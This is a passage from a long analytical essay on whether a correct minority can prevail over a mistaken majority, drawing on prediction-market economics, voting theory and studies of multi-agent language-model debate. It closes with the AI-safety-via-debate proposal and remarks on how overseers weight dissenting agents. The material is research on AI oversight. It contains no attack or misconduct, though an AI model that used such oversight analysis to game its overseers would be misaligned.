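per settled bet. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, and ln 99 is 4.6, so the informed need about 4.6/0.082 = 56 settled bets to reach parity. If the majority believes 0.65, the expected gain is only 0.0056 and parity takes about 816 bets.

| Informed bettors' starting share of the money | Bets to parity, majority believes 0.5 | Bets to parity, majority believes 0.65 |
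|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 390 |
| 1% | 56 | 816 |
| 0.1% | 84 | 1,227 |

Starting with a tenth of the money adds only about 28 bets when the majority is badly wrong. The size of the majority's error matters far more, and small errors take very long to correct. Errors about rare events take even longer. If an event has a probability of 0.2% and the majority believes it is 0.1%, informed bettors with 1% of the money need about 12,000 bets to correct the error.

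Parity also brings the price only partway to the correct one. With half the money on each side, the price in the main example is 0.60. It takes about 92 bets to reach 0.69. These are averages, and with luck either way, the informed bettors' share after 56 bets could easily be as low as 5% or as high as 95%.

The 56 bets take eight weeks if one settles each day and almost five years if one settles each month. A bettor who stakes 40% of his money on each question can have only two bets open at once, so he cannot make up for slow settlement by betting on many questions at once. If no bets settle, no money changes hands and the price stays at 0.502.

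The example also assumes that informed bettors trust their own judgement completely. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the amount given by Kelly's rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to following the rule in full after moving one's belief towards the market price. If informed bettors stake a fifth of the full amount while the majority stakes all of it, the informed bettors' 1% of the money affects the price only as much as 0.2% would, and at first they catch up only about a third as fast.

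Such caution is often sensible. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts did better than 99.7% of participants. A bettor who disagrees with the crowd usually cannot be sure they are in the informed minority. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds that some deference can even help, because when traders naively learn from prices, the price can become more accurate than the best trader.

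### When accurate traders still lose

Market selection holds in more realistic economies too, but only under certain conditions. As Blume and Easley recount, Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the price converges to the beliefs closest to the truth.

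De Long and colleagues argued in a later paper that noise traders could survive as a group even if each one was likely to fail, because a lucky few would become very rich. Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only if there are infinitely many traders. With any finite number, every noise trader's share of the wealth eventually shrinks towards zero, and so does the group's.

A harder problem for market selection is that people also spend money. In Blume and Easley's analysis, who ends up with the wealth depends on both accuracy and patience. Suppose that the majority saves 99% of its wealth between bets and the informed save 90%. Saving less lowers the informed group's log wealth relative to the majority's by ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 per bet, more than the 0.082 they gain by being right, so the majority ends up with nearly all the money. Against a majority that believes 0.65, spending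 an extra 0.6% of wealth per bet would cancel the informed group's advantage. By inference, an AI agent would face the same problem if its careful checking drew on the budget that gives it influence.

Selection can also fail if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who buy the only available asset. One knows that it will double his money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because he expects a better return, and the informed trader has no way to bet against him. The informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to 2.5% in nine periods. A contract that paid only if the optimist was wrong would let the informed trader profit from the mistake. Similarly, if AI agents vote only on a final recommendation, an agent that has spotted one false premise may have no way to back that judgement.

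### Influence without wealth

The price may not recover at once even where mistaken traders lose almost all their money. In the Kelly market, bettors with 1% of the wealth can move the price by at most one percentage point. But Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) show in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that in other markets, irrational traders with a negligible share of the wealth can have a large effect on prices.

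A 2004 draft by Kogan and colleagues gives a simple example. A stock will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, and a bond will pay 1 for certain. With only rational traders, the stock costs half as much as the bond. A noise trader with very little money then buys claims whose payout is largest, as a share of the total available, when the dividend is close to zero. So little is available in those cases that his claims leave the other traders with almost nothing, and they would pay a great deal for slightly more. The bond still pays 1 in those cases, so it becomes much more valuable relative to the stock. The stock's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's, however little money the noise trader has.

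The draft also gives the example of a pessimist who starts with half of the wealth in a market that lasts 50 periods. On the most likely path, he has about 1% left by period 25, but his bets still strongly affect the prices of claims on very bad outcomes. Moderate optimists can even drive the rational traders out if the rational traders are more cautious than Kelly's rule and so hold too little stock for the fastest growth. The optimists' error leads them to hold more.

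These results rely on an economy whose total resources can become very large or very small. In later work, Kogan and colleagues found that market selection holds if total resources stay within fixed limits, or if there is a limit on how risk-averse traders can be relative to their wealth, but that it cannot be extended much beyond those cases. A prediction market with small, fixed stakes is closer to the conditions where selection works, so the 2006 result is probably a greater concern for large financial markets than for a panel of AI forecasters.

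### The same arithmetic for combining models

Computer scientists have rules for combining forecasts without money. A multiplicative-weights rule gives each model a starting weight and uses the weighted average as the group's forecast. After each outcome, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add to 1. The forecast follows the same formula as the Kelly market's price, and the weights follow the same formula as its traders' wealth. A model that correctly forecasts 0.7 when all the others forecast 0.5 therefore also needs about 56 outcomes to go from 1% of the weight to half.

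Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies to both. They measure a forecaster's error by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, added up over all questions. If *L* is the group's total loss and Lᵢ is the loss of a model with starting weight wᵢ, then

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The model's final weight is wᵢ multiplied by e to the power L − Lᵢ, and no weight can exceed 1. A group that gives its best model a starting weight of 1% will therefore lose at most 4.6 more than that model in total, however many questions it answers and even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

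A similar rule works for plain answers. Suppose an overseer halves an agent's weight after each wrong answer. If one agent is right and nine others are wrong on every question, the one outweighs the nine combined after four questions. The rule also protects the group from agents that are merely contrary. Over four disagreements, an agent with the record of the lone dissenters in He and colleagues' test would typically be wrong three times and keep an eighth of its weight, while each member of the majority would be wrong once and keep half.

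All of this depends on someone finding out the truth. If questions arrive weekly and each takes a year to check, the group answers the first 52 with its starting weights. The model that gives 0.7 then reaches parity only after about 108 weeks.

It is worse to settle questions with a judge who shares the majority's mistake. Suppose that the overseer cannot observe the outcomes and relies on a judge who, like the majority, thinks that the event happens half the time. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio is now

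0.5 × ln 1.4 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 = −0.087

per question. The accurate model loses influence slightly faster than it would have gained it from true outcomes. After 56 questions, its weight would typically have fallen from 1% to less than a hundredth of 1%.

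## Theory: when the informed do not act together, or their opponents do

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, study arbitrageurs who live forever, are risk-neutral, and together have enough money to correct any error in the price. The error lasts anyway because none of them knows when the others will act, a problem they call synchronization risk.

In their model, an asset's value changes by a fraction β at a random date, t₀, but its price does not. Suppose the value falls, leaving the price too high. Noise traders do not notice. Arbitrageurs learn of the fall one after another, at a constant rate, over a period η called the awareness window. Each then knows how far the price has to drop, but not whether he is among the first or the last to find out.

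No arbitrageur can bring the price down alone. Each can sell only a limited amount, and noise traders buy it all because they mistake the selling for a random fluctuation. The price falls only when the share of arbitrageurs who have sold reaches a threshold, κ. The threshold starts at κ₀ and shrinks steadily as noise traders lose confidence. After a time *T* it reaches zero, and the price corrects without any arbitrage.

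Selling too early is expensive. To bet that the price will fall, an arbitrageur has to borrow the asset and sell it, which means paying the lender a fee, tying up money as security and taking on extra risk. The model combines these into a holding cost, *c*, per unit of time.

### Why each arbitrageur waits

Ideally, an arbitrageur would sell just before the price falls. He sells in the week when the holding cost equals the chance of a fall that week multiplied by the gain, β.

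In an invented example, the price has to fall by 10%, and betting on the fall costs 0.5% of the price a week. The awareness window is 40 weeks. The threshold starts at 75% of arbitrageurs and would reach zero after 150 weeks. For simplicity, every start date is equally likely.

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's solution, each arbitrageur then waits 30 weeks after learning of the error, and the price falls in week 50. When an arbitrageur learns of the error, he knows the fall is 50 weeks away if he was the first to find out and 10 weeks away if he was the last. Ten weeks after he learns of the error, the chance of a fall in the coming week is one in 40, so a bet would gain 0.25% on average and cost 0.5%. After 30 weeks without a fall, at most 20 weeks remain, so the chance is one in 20 and the expected gain equals the cost.

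By week 40 every arbitrageur knows the price is wrong, but only 25% have sold, and sales by 55% would be enough to correct it. If each had sold on learning of the error, the price would have fallen after 25 weeks.

They hold back because the error is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The last arbitrageur learns of the error in week 40, but he thinks he might be the first to know. It would take until week 80 for everyone to know that everyone knows, and by then the price has already fallen. Each further level of knowledge would take another 40 weeks.

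If t₀ were common knowledge, everyone could work out when the price would fall. Each arbitrageur would try to sell slightly earlier than the rest, which would bring the fall forward until they all sold immediately. In the example, an awareness window of 30 weeks or less is already short enough to stop them waiting.

### What makes the error last

As long as arbitrageurs wait at all, and every start date is equally likely, the error lasts for

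T × (1 − β/(c × η × κ₀))

The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Each arbitrageur waits | The error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Holding cost of 0.6% a week, not 0.5% | 50 weeks | 67 weeks |
| Awareness window of 50 weeks, not 40 | 50 weeks | 70 weeks |
| Threshold starting at 90%, not 75% | 47 weeks | 67 weeks |
| Price has to fall by 12%, not 10% | 6 weeks | 30 weeks |

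Lengthening the awareness window by 10 weeks makes the error last 20 weeks longer. If nobody waited, slower learning would add only 5 weeks. The other 15 arise because each arbitrageur waits longer when he expects the others to wait longer.

Large errors end sooner because they are more profitable to bet against. In the example, nobody waits if the error is 12.5% or more, so synchronization risk mainly prolongs errors of moderate size. Shleifer and Vishny reach the opposite result, in which arbitrageurs are weakest when the price is furthest from value.

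Errors can also persist because nobody is looking for them. Because one arbitrageur selling alone achieves nothing, each has little reason to research information that the others ignore, even if it matters more for the asset's value than the information they follow.

The most questionable assumption is that the price does not move until the threshold is reached. If it fell a little with every sale, arbitrageurs could work out how many others had sold. Abreu and Brunnermeier reply that real prices also move with the mood of noise traders, so a small fall is ambiguous. In an extended version of the model, arbitrageurs who learned of the error long ago treat such a fall as the start of the correction and sell. Those who learned recently expect a rebound and buy, even though they know the price is too high.

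### Profiting from the error

Waiting saves arbitrageurs holding costs in the 2002 model. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), it also makes them money, because they already own the asset and its price is growing faster than the risk-free rate. Noise traders drive this growth because they believe in a new economy. After t₀ the asset's value no longer justifies the growth, so a rising share of the price is a bubble. Arbitrageurs again learn of this one after another. The price crashes when a fixed share κ of them has sold or, if that never happens, when the bubble reaches a maximum size.

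An arbitrageur who sells gives up the extra growth. One who stays risks losing the bubble's whole share of the price. If *g* is the growth rate of the price and *r* the risk-free rate, and every start date is again equally likely, the crash comes when the bubble's share of the price is

η × κ × (g − r)

With an awareness window of 40 weeks, a threshold of 75% and extra growth of 2% a week, the bubble makes up 60% of the price when it bursts. It takes about 46 weeks to grow that large, so it lasts almost six weeks after every arbitrageur has learned of it. Each stays invested for about 16 weeks after finding out. By then the chance of a crash is one in 30 each week, so the expected loss from a 60% fall cancels the extra 2% growth. The three quarters of arbitrageurs who learned earliest sell in time, and the rest are caught in the crash.

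If noise traders were going to give up before the bubble reached 60% of the price, the arbitrageurs' selling would not change the date of the crash. The arbitrageurs would still sell at some point, but too few would have sold by that date to cause the crash.

Fund managers behaved similarly during the internet bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran an $8.2 billion fund for George Soros, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but kept them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger fund refused to buy them and closed because its returns could not keep up. These cases fit the model, though Tiger's also fits Shleifer and Vishny's account, in which investors judge a manager by recent returns.

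### Why a public event can end the error at once

A date that everyone can foresee, such as Friday the 13th, has no effect in the 2003 model, because arbitrageurs already account for it. An unexpected public event can burst the bubble even if it carries no information about the asset. In the example, three quarters of arbitrageurs know of the bubble by week 30. If an event in week 31 prompted all of them to sell, the price would crash immediately, about 15 weeks earlier than it otherwise would. This is one explanation for why minor news sometimes moves prices a lot.

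The same event in week 20 would not burst the bubble, because only half of the arbitrageurs would know there was one. They would infer from its survival that it had started recently and had longer to run, so those who had sold would buy back in. A failed attack therefore strengthens the bubble for a while.

Success also depends on arbitrageurs expecting one another to respond. If each expects the others to ignore the event, each does best to ignore it too. There are many possible events, so arbitrageurs must also coordinate on which one to respond to.

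An arbitrageur could try to create the event by announcing that the price is wrong. In the 2002 model, anyone who has already sold would want to do this, since a quicker correction saves holding costs. But uninformed traders would also like to move the price in their favour by making such announcements, so the others have reason to doubt any announcement.

### AI agents that pay for objecting alone

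Applying these models to AI agents is an inference. The nearest equivalent to a holding cost is a penalty for objecting alone, such as an overseer giving less weight to an agent that few others agree with.

Suppose that four of ten agents know that the group's answer is wrong, and that the overseer checks the answer only if at least three agents object. An objector gains a point of trust if the check takes place and loses a point if it does not. If each of the four thinks that each of the others has a 30% chance of objecting, it sees only a 22% chance that at least two of them will. It would then lose 0.57 points on average by objecting, so all four stay silent. If each puts the chance at 70%, it would gain 0.57 points on average by objecting, so all four object. The agents have the same knowledge in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

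A shared signal could change those expectations. If a test of the answer failed where all ten agents could see it, each dissenter would know the others had seen it too. Sending the same result to each agent privately would help less, because none could be sure the others had received it.

In simultaneous blind reporting, every agent answers before seeing any other answer, so no agent has to be the first to object. The overseer sees the four dissenting answers together. They would still lose a plain vote by six to four, so the overseer needs a rule for substantial disagreement, such as checking the answer whenever it occurs. The overseer must not penalise the dissenters afterwards, or agents will learn to report what they expect the majority to say. Group debate usually begins with a blind round, so the overseer would often only need to keep and use those first answers.

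This explanation assumes that agents respond to the penalty. Language models may not, just as the promise of points did not help in Wynn and colleagues' debates. The problem is probably more serious for agents rewarded during training for agreeing than for agents that have only read about a penalty.

### How a manipulator could improve a price

Unlike noise traders, who are wrong by accident, a manipulator wants the price to be wrong, perhaps to influence a decision that depends on it, and is willing to lose money to make it so. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make the price more accurate on average.

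They adapt a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given that total. An informed trader can profit because noise traders' orders partly hide his own.

Suppose a contract's value has a standard deviation of 20 cents around the public estimate, and noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 100 contracts. In Kyle's basic model, a single trader who knows the value then expects to earn $10, and his trading halves the variance of the error in the price. If the noise doubles to 200 contracts, the market maker moves the price half as far for each contract and the informed trader trades twice as many. The price is as accurate as before, but he now expects to earn $20. If finding out the value costs $15, it is worthwhile only in the noisier market, so the extra noise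 makes the price more accurate.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders do not know. Those traders can allow for the target's average, so it does not affect prices. Their remaining uncertainty about the target acts like extra noise, which raises the reward for informed trading and gives traders more reason to become informed.

A manipulator can still move the price on a particular occasion. Hanson explains in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* that buying raises the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. The claim about accuracy holds on average, across everything the manipulator might want and the other traders might know. Hanson calls the result a reasonable presumption, not an absolute guarantee.

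A commenter on the post asked how a trader with real inside information could prove that he was not a manipulator. In Kyle's model he does not have to prove it, but he has to trade more. Doubling the noise doubles both his expected profit and the number of contracts he needs to trade. Traders in the model can do this because their budgets are unlimited, but Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs could not afford it. The argument therefore holds only if informed traders have plenty of capital, expect manipulation and can obtain better information when doing so is profitable.

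In the laboratory experiments in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010), determined and well-funded manipulators could stop a market from producing informative prices and could mislead people who relied on those prices. The offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted remained informative. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, suspicion of manipulation alone led managers to trust the market less and choose worse policies.

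### A simulated manipulator

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market on a two-way election with 100 well-informed bettors. At every step, each bettor received a noisy signal of the true state of the race, updated an estimate and bet according to a budget and a taste for risk. The study then added one "whale", a rich bettor whose valuation was fixed at 0.60 when the correct price was expected to be 0.50. It varied the whale's share of all the money and ran 100 simulations for each share.

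The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what Smart and colleagues consider a meaningful error. That is roughly 67 times the budget of an average bettor. They also derived a formula for the price once it has settled down:

error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation

This is again the wealth-weighted average from the Kelly market. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 cents too high raises the price by 4 cents. The 40% figure depends on the whale being only slightly wrong. By the same formula, a whale who valued the contract at 0.90 could cause the same 4-cent error with 10% of the money.

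In the formula, the error lasts as long as the whale keeps its share of the money, although Smart and colleagues describe these distortions as temporary. In a Kelly market, it would take about 88 settled questions to reduce this whale's share from 40% to 10%, and an election settles only once.

Bettors who follow the price make the error worse. If the others move their estimates halfway towards the market price, the 4-cent error grows to 5.7 cents, because the whale's money now also affects what they believe. If they copy the price completely, the price settles at the whale's 0.60. In the simulations, small and moderate herding barely changed how quickly the price recovered from a shock, but complete herding slowed the recovery and made the price oscillate. Recovery was also slower when bettors were slow to update their estimates.

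The simulation supports the first step of Hanson and Oprea's argument, since well-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present. It cannot test the next step because the number of bettors and the quality of their information are fixed, so higher profits cannot attract new bettors or fund research. The two results are compatible if the simulation describes a market before informed traders have had time to respond and the theory describes it afterwards.

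Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of orders or budgets to restrain whales. Such limits would also restrain an informed trader who wanted to bet heavily against a mistaken majority. If every bettor had the same budget, the price in their formula would be the plain average of the bettors' estimates, and a truthful minority would have influence only in proportion to its size.

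## Theory: voting and debating agents with nothing at stake

In a plain vote, being right or wrong does not change an agent's influence, so a truthful minority cannot outbid a mistaken majority or wait for it to run out of money. The minority can win only if the vote-counting rule favours it or some of the majority change their minds.

### Why majorities are usually right

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classical argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters, *N*, choose between two answers, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

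P = sum of C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), for every h above N/2

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick *h* voters out of *N*. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 75% by majority, and 101 of them reach 98%.

When voters are right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than a single voter. If each of the eleven is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. This can happen on particular questions even in a group that is accurate overall. For example, a model that solves most arithmetic problems may still fail most of those whose wording makes a cost easy to miss.

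With more than two possible answers, a group can vote correctly even if each voter is right less than half the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group will pick the right answer as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any single wrong one. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points over the most likely wrong answer, the guarantee applies only to groups of more than 400 agents.

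Truthful minorities sometimes lose even when all of Condorcet's assumptions hold. If the eleven voters split six to five, five votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right with probability 60%, the same as for a single voter. In the other 40% of such splits, five truthful voters lose to six mistaken ones. No way of counting the votes could prevent this, because all eleven voters are equally accurate.

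### Shared errors

Errors that voters share do not cancel out. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors, the share of correct votes varies as much from question to question as it would with

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.7 therefore count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so even a million of these agents would count as only 1.43. By an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), ten agents that are each right 60% of the time would reach 74% by majority if they were independent, but only 59% at a correlation of 0.7.

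The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. The agents in the two invented groups below have the same accuracy and the same correlation, but the groups' majorities are right at very different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's accuracy on five sixths of the questions | 68% | 52% |
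| Each agent's accuracy on the remaining sixth | 20% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Error correlation | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Effective number for 11 agents | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 11 | 75% | 63% |
| Accuracy of a majority in a huge group | 83% | almost 100% |

*Odds Law* proves the general rule behind the last row. In a huge group, the majority is wrong on exactly those questions where each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Only group A has such questions. Adding agents to group A makes the majority more reliable on most questions, but it also makes the few agents that answer the hard ones correctly more certain to be outvoted.

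Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that voters who never speak to one another can still share misleading evidence or a misleading way of thinking. Their votes can be treated as independent if we consider only cases with the same shared evidence, but in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading, and most voters will probably be wrong. The quality of the shared evidence therefore limits how reliable even a very large jury can be.

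A more sophisticated rule for counting votes may not help. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each agent's judgement as having one part shared by all the agents and one part private to that agent. If the shared part accounts for 70% of the variance and each agent errs 40% of the time, the majority vote is wrong at least 38% of the time, however many agents vote. Any rule that uses only the votes leaves some error.

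### When the minority should win

If some agents are more accurate than others, the larger side is not always the better bet. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for two equally likely answers and independent errors. Each voter gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the greater total weight wins. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first weight is 5.4 times the second, so one such expert should outweigh five of the others, but not six. If the expert disagrees with all five, the odds are 9 to 7.6 in the expert's favour, a probability of 54%.

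As a group, these six are right 90% of the time if they always follow the expert, but 77% of the time if their votes count equally and a coin toss breaks ties.

Weighting votes can also make a group more accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two experts who are right 90% of the time and three other voters who are right 60% of the time. If all five votes count equally, the majority is right 87.7% of the time. Giving the experts' votes more weight raises this to 92.7%, because the group then follows the experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they do not.

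These weights are optimal only if errors are independent. If the five weaker voters always gave the same answer, they should together get the weight of one voter, and any independent dissenter who was right more than 60% of the time should outweigh them all. Errors that offset one another are even more useful than independent ones. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one, and the other two are each right with some high probability. If that probability is 90%, each voter is right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters with that accuracy.

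Using the weights requires knowing which agents are accurate. If the supposed expert in the group of six is right only 60% of the time, following it is less accurate than an equal vote, which would be right 68% of the time. Of these two rules, following the agent is better if there is at least a 39% chance that it really is an expert.

Shapley and Grofman suggest using past records or, if there are none, asking the voters to rate one another. Peer ratings would probably have the same weakness as an overseer who rewards agreement, since the mistaken majority would be rating the dissenters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested was right. The majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%, but a designer would have needed an answer key to identify that model.

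### How repeated answers drown out the rest

Debate gives the minority a chance to change votes before anyone counts them. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model what an agent does when it reads the others' answers. They assume that it infers an underlying idea, which they call a latent concept, and that its next answer depends only on that idea and on the model itself. It weighs each possible idea by

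prior belief × fit with the question × fit with answer 1 × fit with answer 2 × …

In the party problem, the two ideas might be that the food counts and that it does not. Suppose an agent's prior belief and the question together favour counting the food by 9 to 1. The question enters the calculation once, however many agents answer it. Suppose also that each answer of 10 favours counting the food by a further 3 to 1, and each answer of 8 favours ignoring it by 3 to 1. After reading one 10 and two 8s, the agent still favours the right idea, counting the food, by 3 to 1. After one 10 and five 8s, it favours the wrong idea by 9 to 1.

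Multiplying this way is correct if the answers are independent evidence. But if five copies of one model make the same mistake, the agent counts that mistake five times.

Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model. As the number of identical agents grows without limit, the chance that another round changes the leading idea falls to zero. As the number of similar answers grows without limit, only the idea behind them determines the next answer. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. The first two results are limits, so they do not show how quickly the leading idea would stop changing in a debate between three or six agents.

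To test whether models follow the majority, Estornell and Liu chose an answer at random and had some of 11 models argue for it, while the rest argued for another. The more often a model saw the chosen answer, the more likely it was to repeat it. Showing the model only the five most dissimilar responses weakened the effect.

In their main tests, debate usually did better than a single model. Six copies of GPT-3.5 answered 88% of arithmetic questions correctly after debating, compared with 53% for one copy. But this comparison cannot show whether the discussion helped, because a vote among six copies that had not debated might also have beaten one.

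### Debate that changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues had five agents answer questions from seven standard tests and compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after debate. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the vote before debate averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate designs averaged 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well either way.

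They explain this with a model in which each agent holds some points for each answer and picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the points. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it sees, including its own. Suppose three identical agents each start with two points for the right answer and one for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 67%. The table shows how the first round changes that probability.

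| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 83% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% |
| 1 | 22% | 50% |
| 0 | 4% | 33% |

The average of the last column, weighted by probability, is still 67%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when identical agents all read one another.

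Debate that is neutral on average still leaves a truthful minority worse off. In the row with one right answer, each agent's chance of being right falls from 67% to 50%, and later rounds do not raise it on average. The gains come in debates where the majority started out right.

The final vote can also get worse while individual accuracy stays the same, because the agents' errors become correlated once they have read the same answers. In this example, the vote is right 74.1% of the time before the debate and 72.4% after one round.

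The measurements fit the model only roughly. On most tests, the agents' average accuracy hardly changed over five rounds, but on formal logic Qwen's fell steadily from 49% to 40%. A martingale can fall by chance in one debate, but a steady fall averaged over 126 questions suggests that the agents were more easily persuaded by wrong answers than by right ones.

Choi and colleagues also tried locking in each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. Agents had evidently been finding right answers and then losing them or failing to pass them on. This method isn't practical because it requires the answer key. The practical substitutes that Choi and colleagues tested favour the majority's answer. On average, these made debate more accurate, but no more accurate than the immediate vote, and they would make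 it harder for a correct minority to change the result.

### A threshold for conformity

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. Let *m* be the average of the agents' choices, counting one answer as +1 and the other as −1. In a large group of identical agents, the average in the next round is

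tanh((λ × z × m + h) / T)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Here *λ* is the agents' conformity, *z* is the number of others each one sees, *h* is its own leaning towards one answer, and *T* is the amount of randomness in its choices. For a language model, *T* corresponds to the sampling temperature, a setting that makes its output more or less varied.

When λz/T exceeds 1, a slight leaning can grow into near-unanimity. Below that threshold, the group ends up only a little more one-sided than its members would be alone.

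Okawa is concerned with bias, but the equation also applies to a truthful minority. Suppose each agent would be right 52.5% of the time on its own. The table shows the outcome the equation predicts from two starting points.

| Conformity relative to noise (λz/T) | Right in the end, if 20% start right | Right in the end, if 80% start right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
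| 1.5 | 8% | 94% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

Moderate conformity helps because it amplifies the agents' slight leaning towards the truth. Above the threshold, the group amplifies whichever answer it started with, so a mistaken majority can survive even though every agent would lean towards the truth on its own. At a ratio of 1.5, a mistaken majority is sure to collapse only if agents would be right more than about 60% of the time on their own. At a ratio of 2, they would need to be right more than about 74% of the time.

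The sharp threshold exists only in very large groups. Okawa finds that it becomes a gradual change in groups of three to ten, the usual size for a debate. Mixing different models makes the change even more gradual.

In the controlled experiments, agents chose between two meaningless symbols or assigned jobs to a man or a woman, and saw only one another's choices. Lower temperatures produced more one-sided groups, as the model predicts. But low temperature also makes identical agents agree without discussion, so this is weak evidence of conformity. The results for mixed groups are better evidence, because Okawa predicted fairly closely what a mixed group would do using each AI model's conformity and bias, as estimated from groups of identical agents.

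These tasks had no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show whether a truthful minority would lose. Two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging the quality of other models' answers, come closer to testing this. In both, low temperatures led to a biased consensus within one or two rounds and to worse decisions. But in the theoretical model, raising the temperature weakens the agents' leaning towards the truth as well as their conformity.

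### Reading the argument

In Choi and colleagues' equations, an answer of 10 adds one point whether or not it comes with a proof. Okawa's agents had no arguments to read. Neither model allows for an agent that checks the arithmetic and ignores how many others answered 8.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends Choi and colleagues' model by having each agent judge the arguments as well as count the answers. If those judgements tend to favour the truth, expected accuracy rises from round to round. In the example with three agents, seeing one right answer and two wrong ones lowered each agent's chance of being right to 50%. To bring it back to 67%, reading the correct argument would have to count as much as three more agents giving the right answer.

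Confidence can have the same effect if agents are more confident when they are right. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that expected accuracy then rises when agents give more weight to confident answers. They had to train their models for this, because language models often sound confident when they are wrong. They also started some debates with as many different answers as possible, which removes duplicates of a popular mistake but does not change how agents respond to what they read.

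In Estornell and Liu's model, one strong argument can outweigh several wrong answers. Each ordinary answer in the example above shifted the odds by a factor of 3, so six wrong answers shift them by a factor of 729. A proof that was a thousand times more likely to come from an agent with the right idea than from one without it would outweigh all six. Similarly, according to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) shows that debate can beat voting if at least one early response strongly reflects the right idea.

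Real agents may not give a good argument that much weight. In Choi and colleagues' tests, agents read one another's full responses, yet their accuracy rarely rose. Most of them were small models, well behind those of late 2026, and stronger models may be better at recognising a proof.

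## Theory: when one honest agent is enough

A truthful agent in group debate has to change the minds of other agents, which may count answers instead of checking them. In judged debate, it has to convince only the judge. It can do this by pointing out one false step in the other side's argument, no matter how many agents believe that argument.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

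### Narrowing a claim to one number

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the prime numbers in a range. In a small version, there are six primes between 1 and 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, she splits that half in two, and so on.

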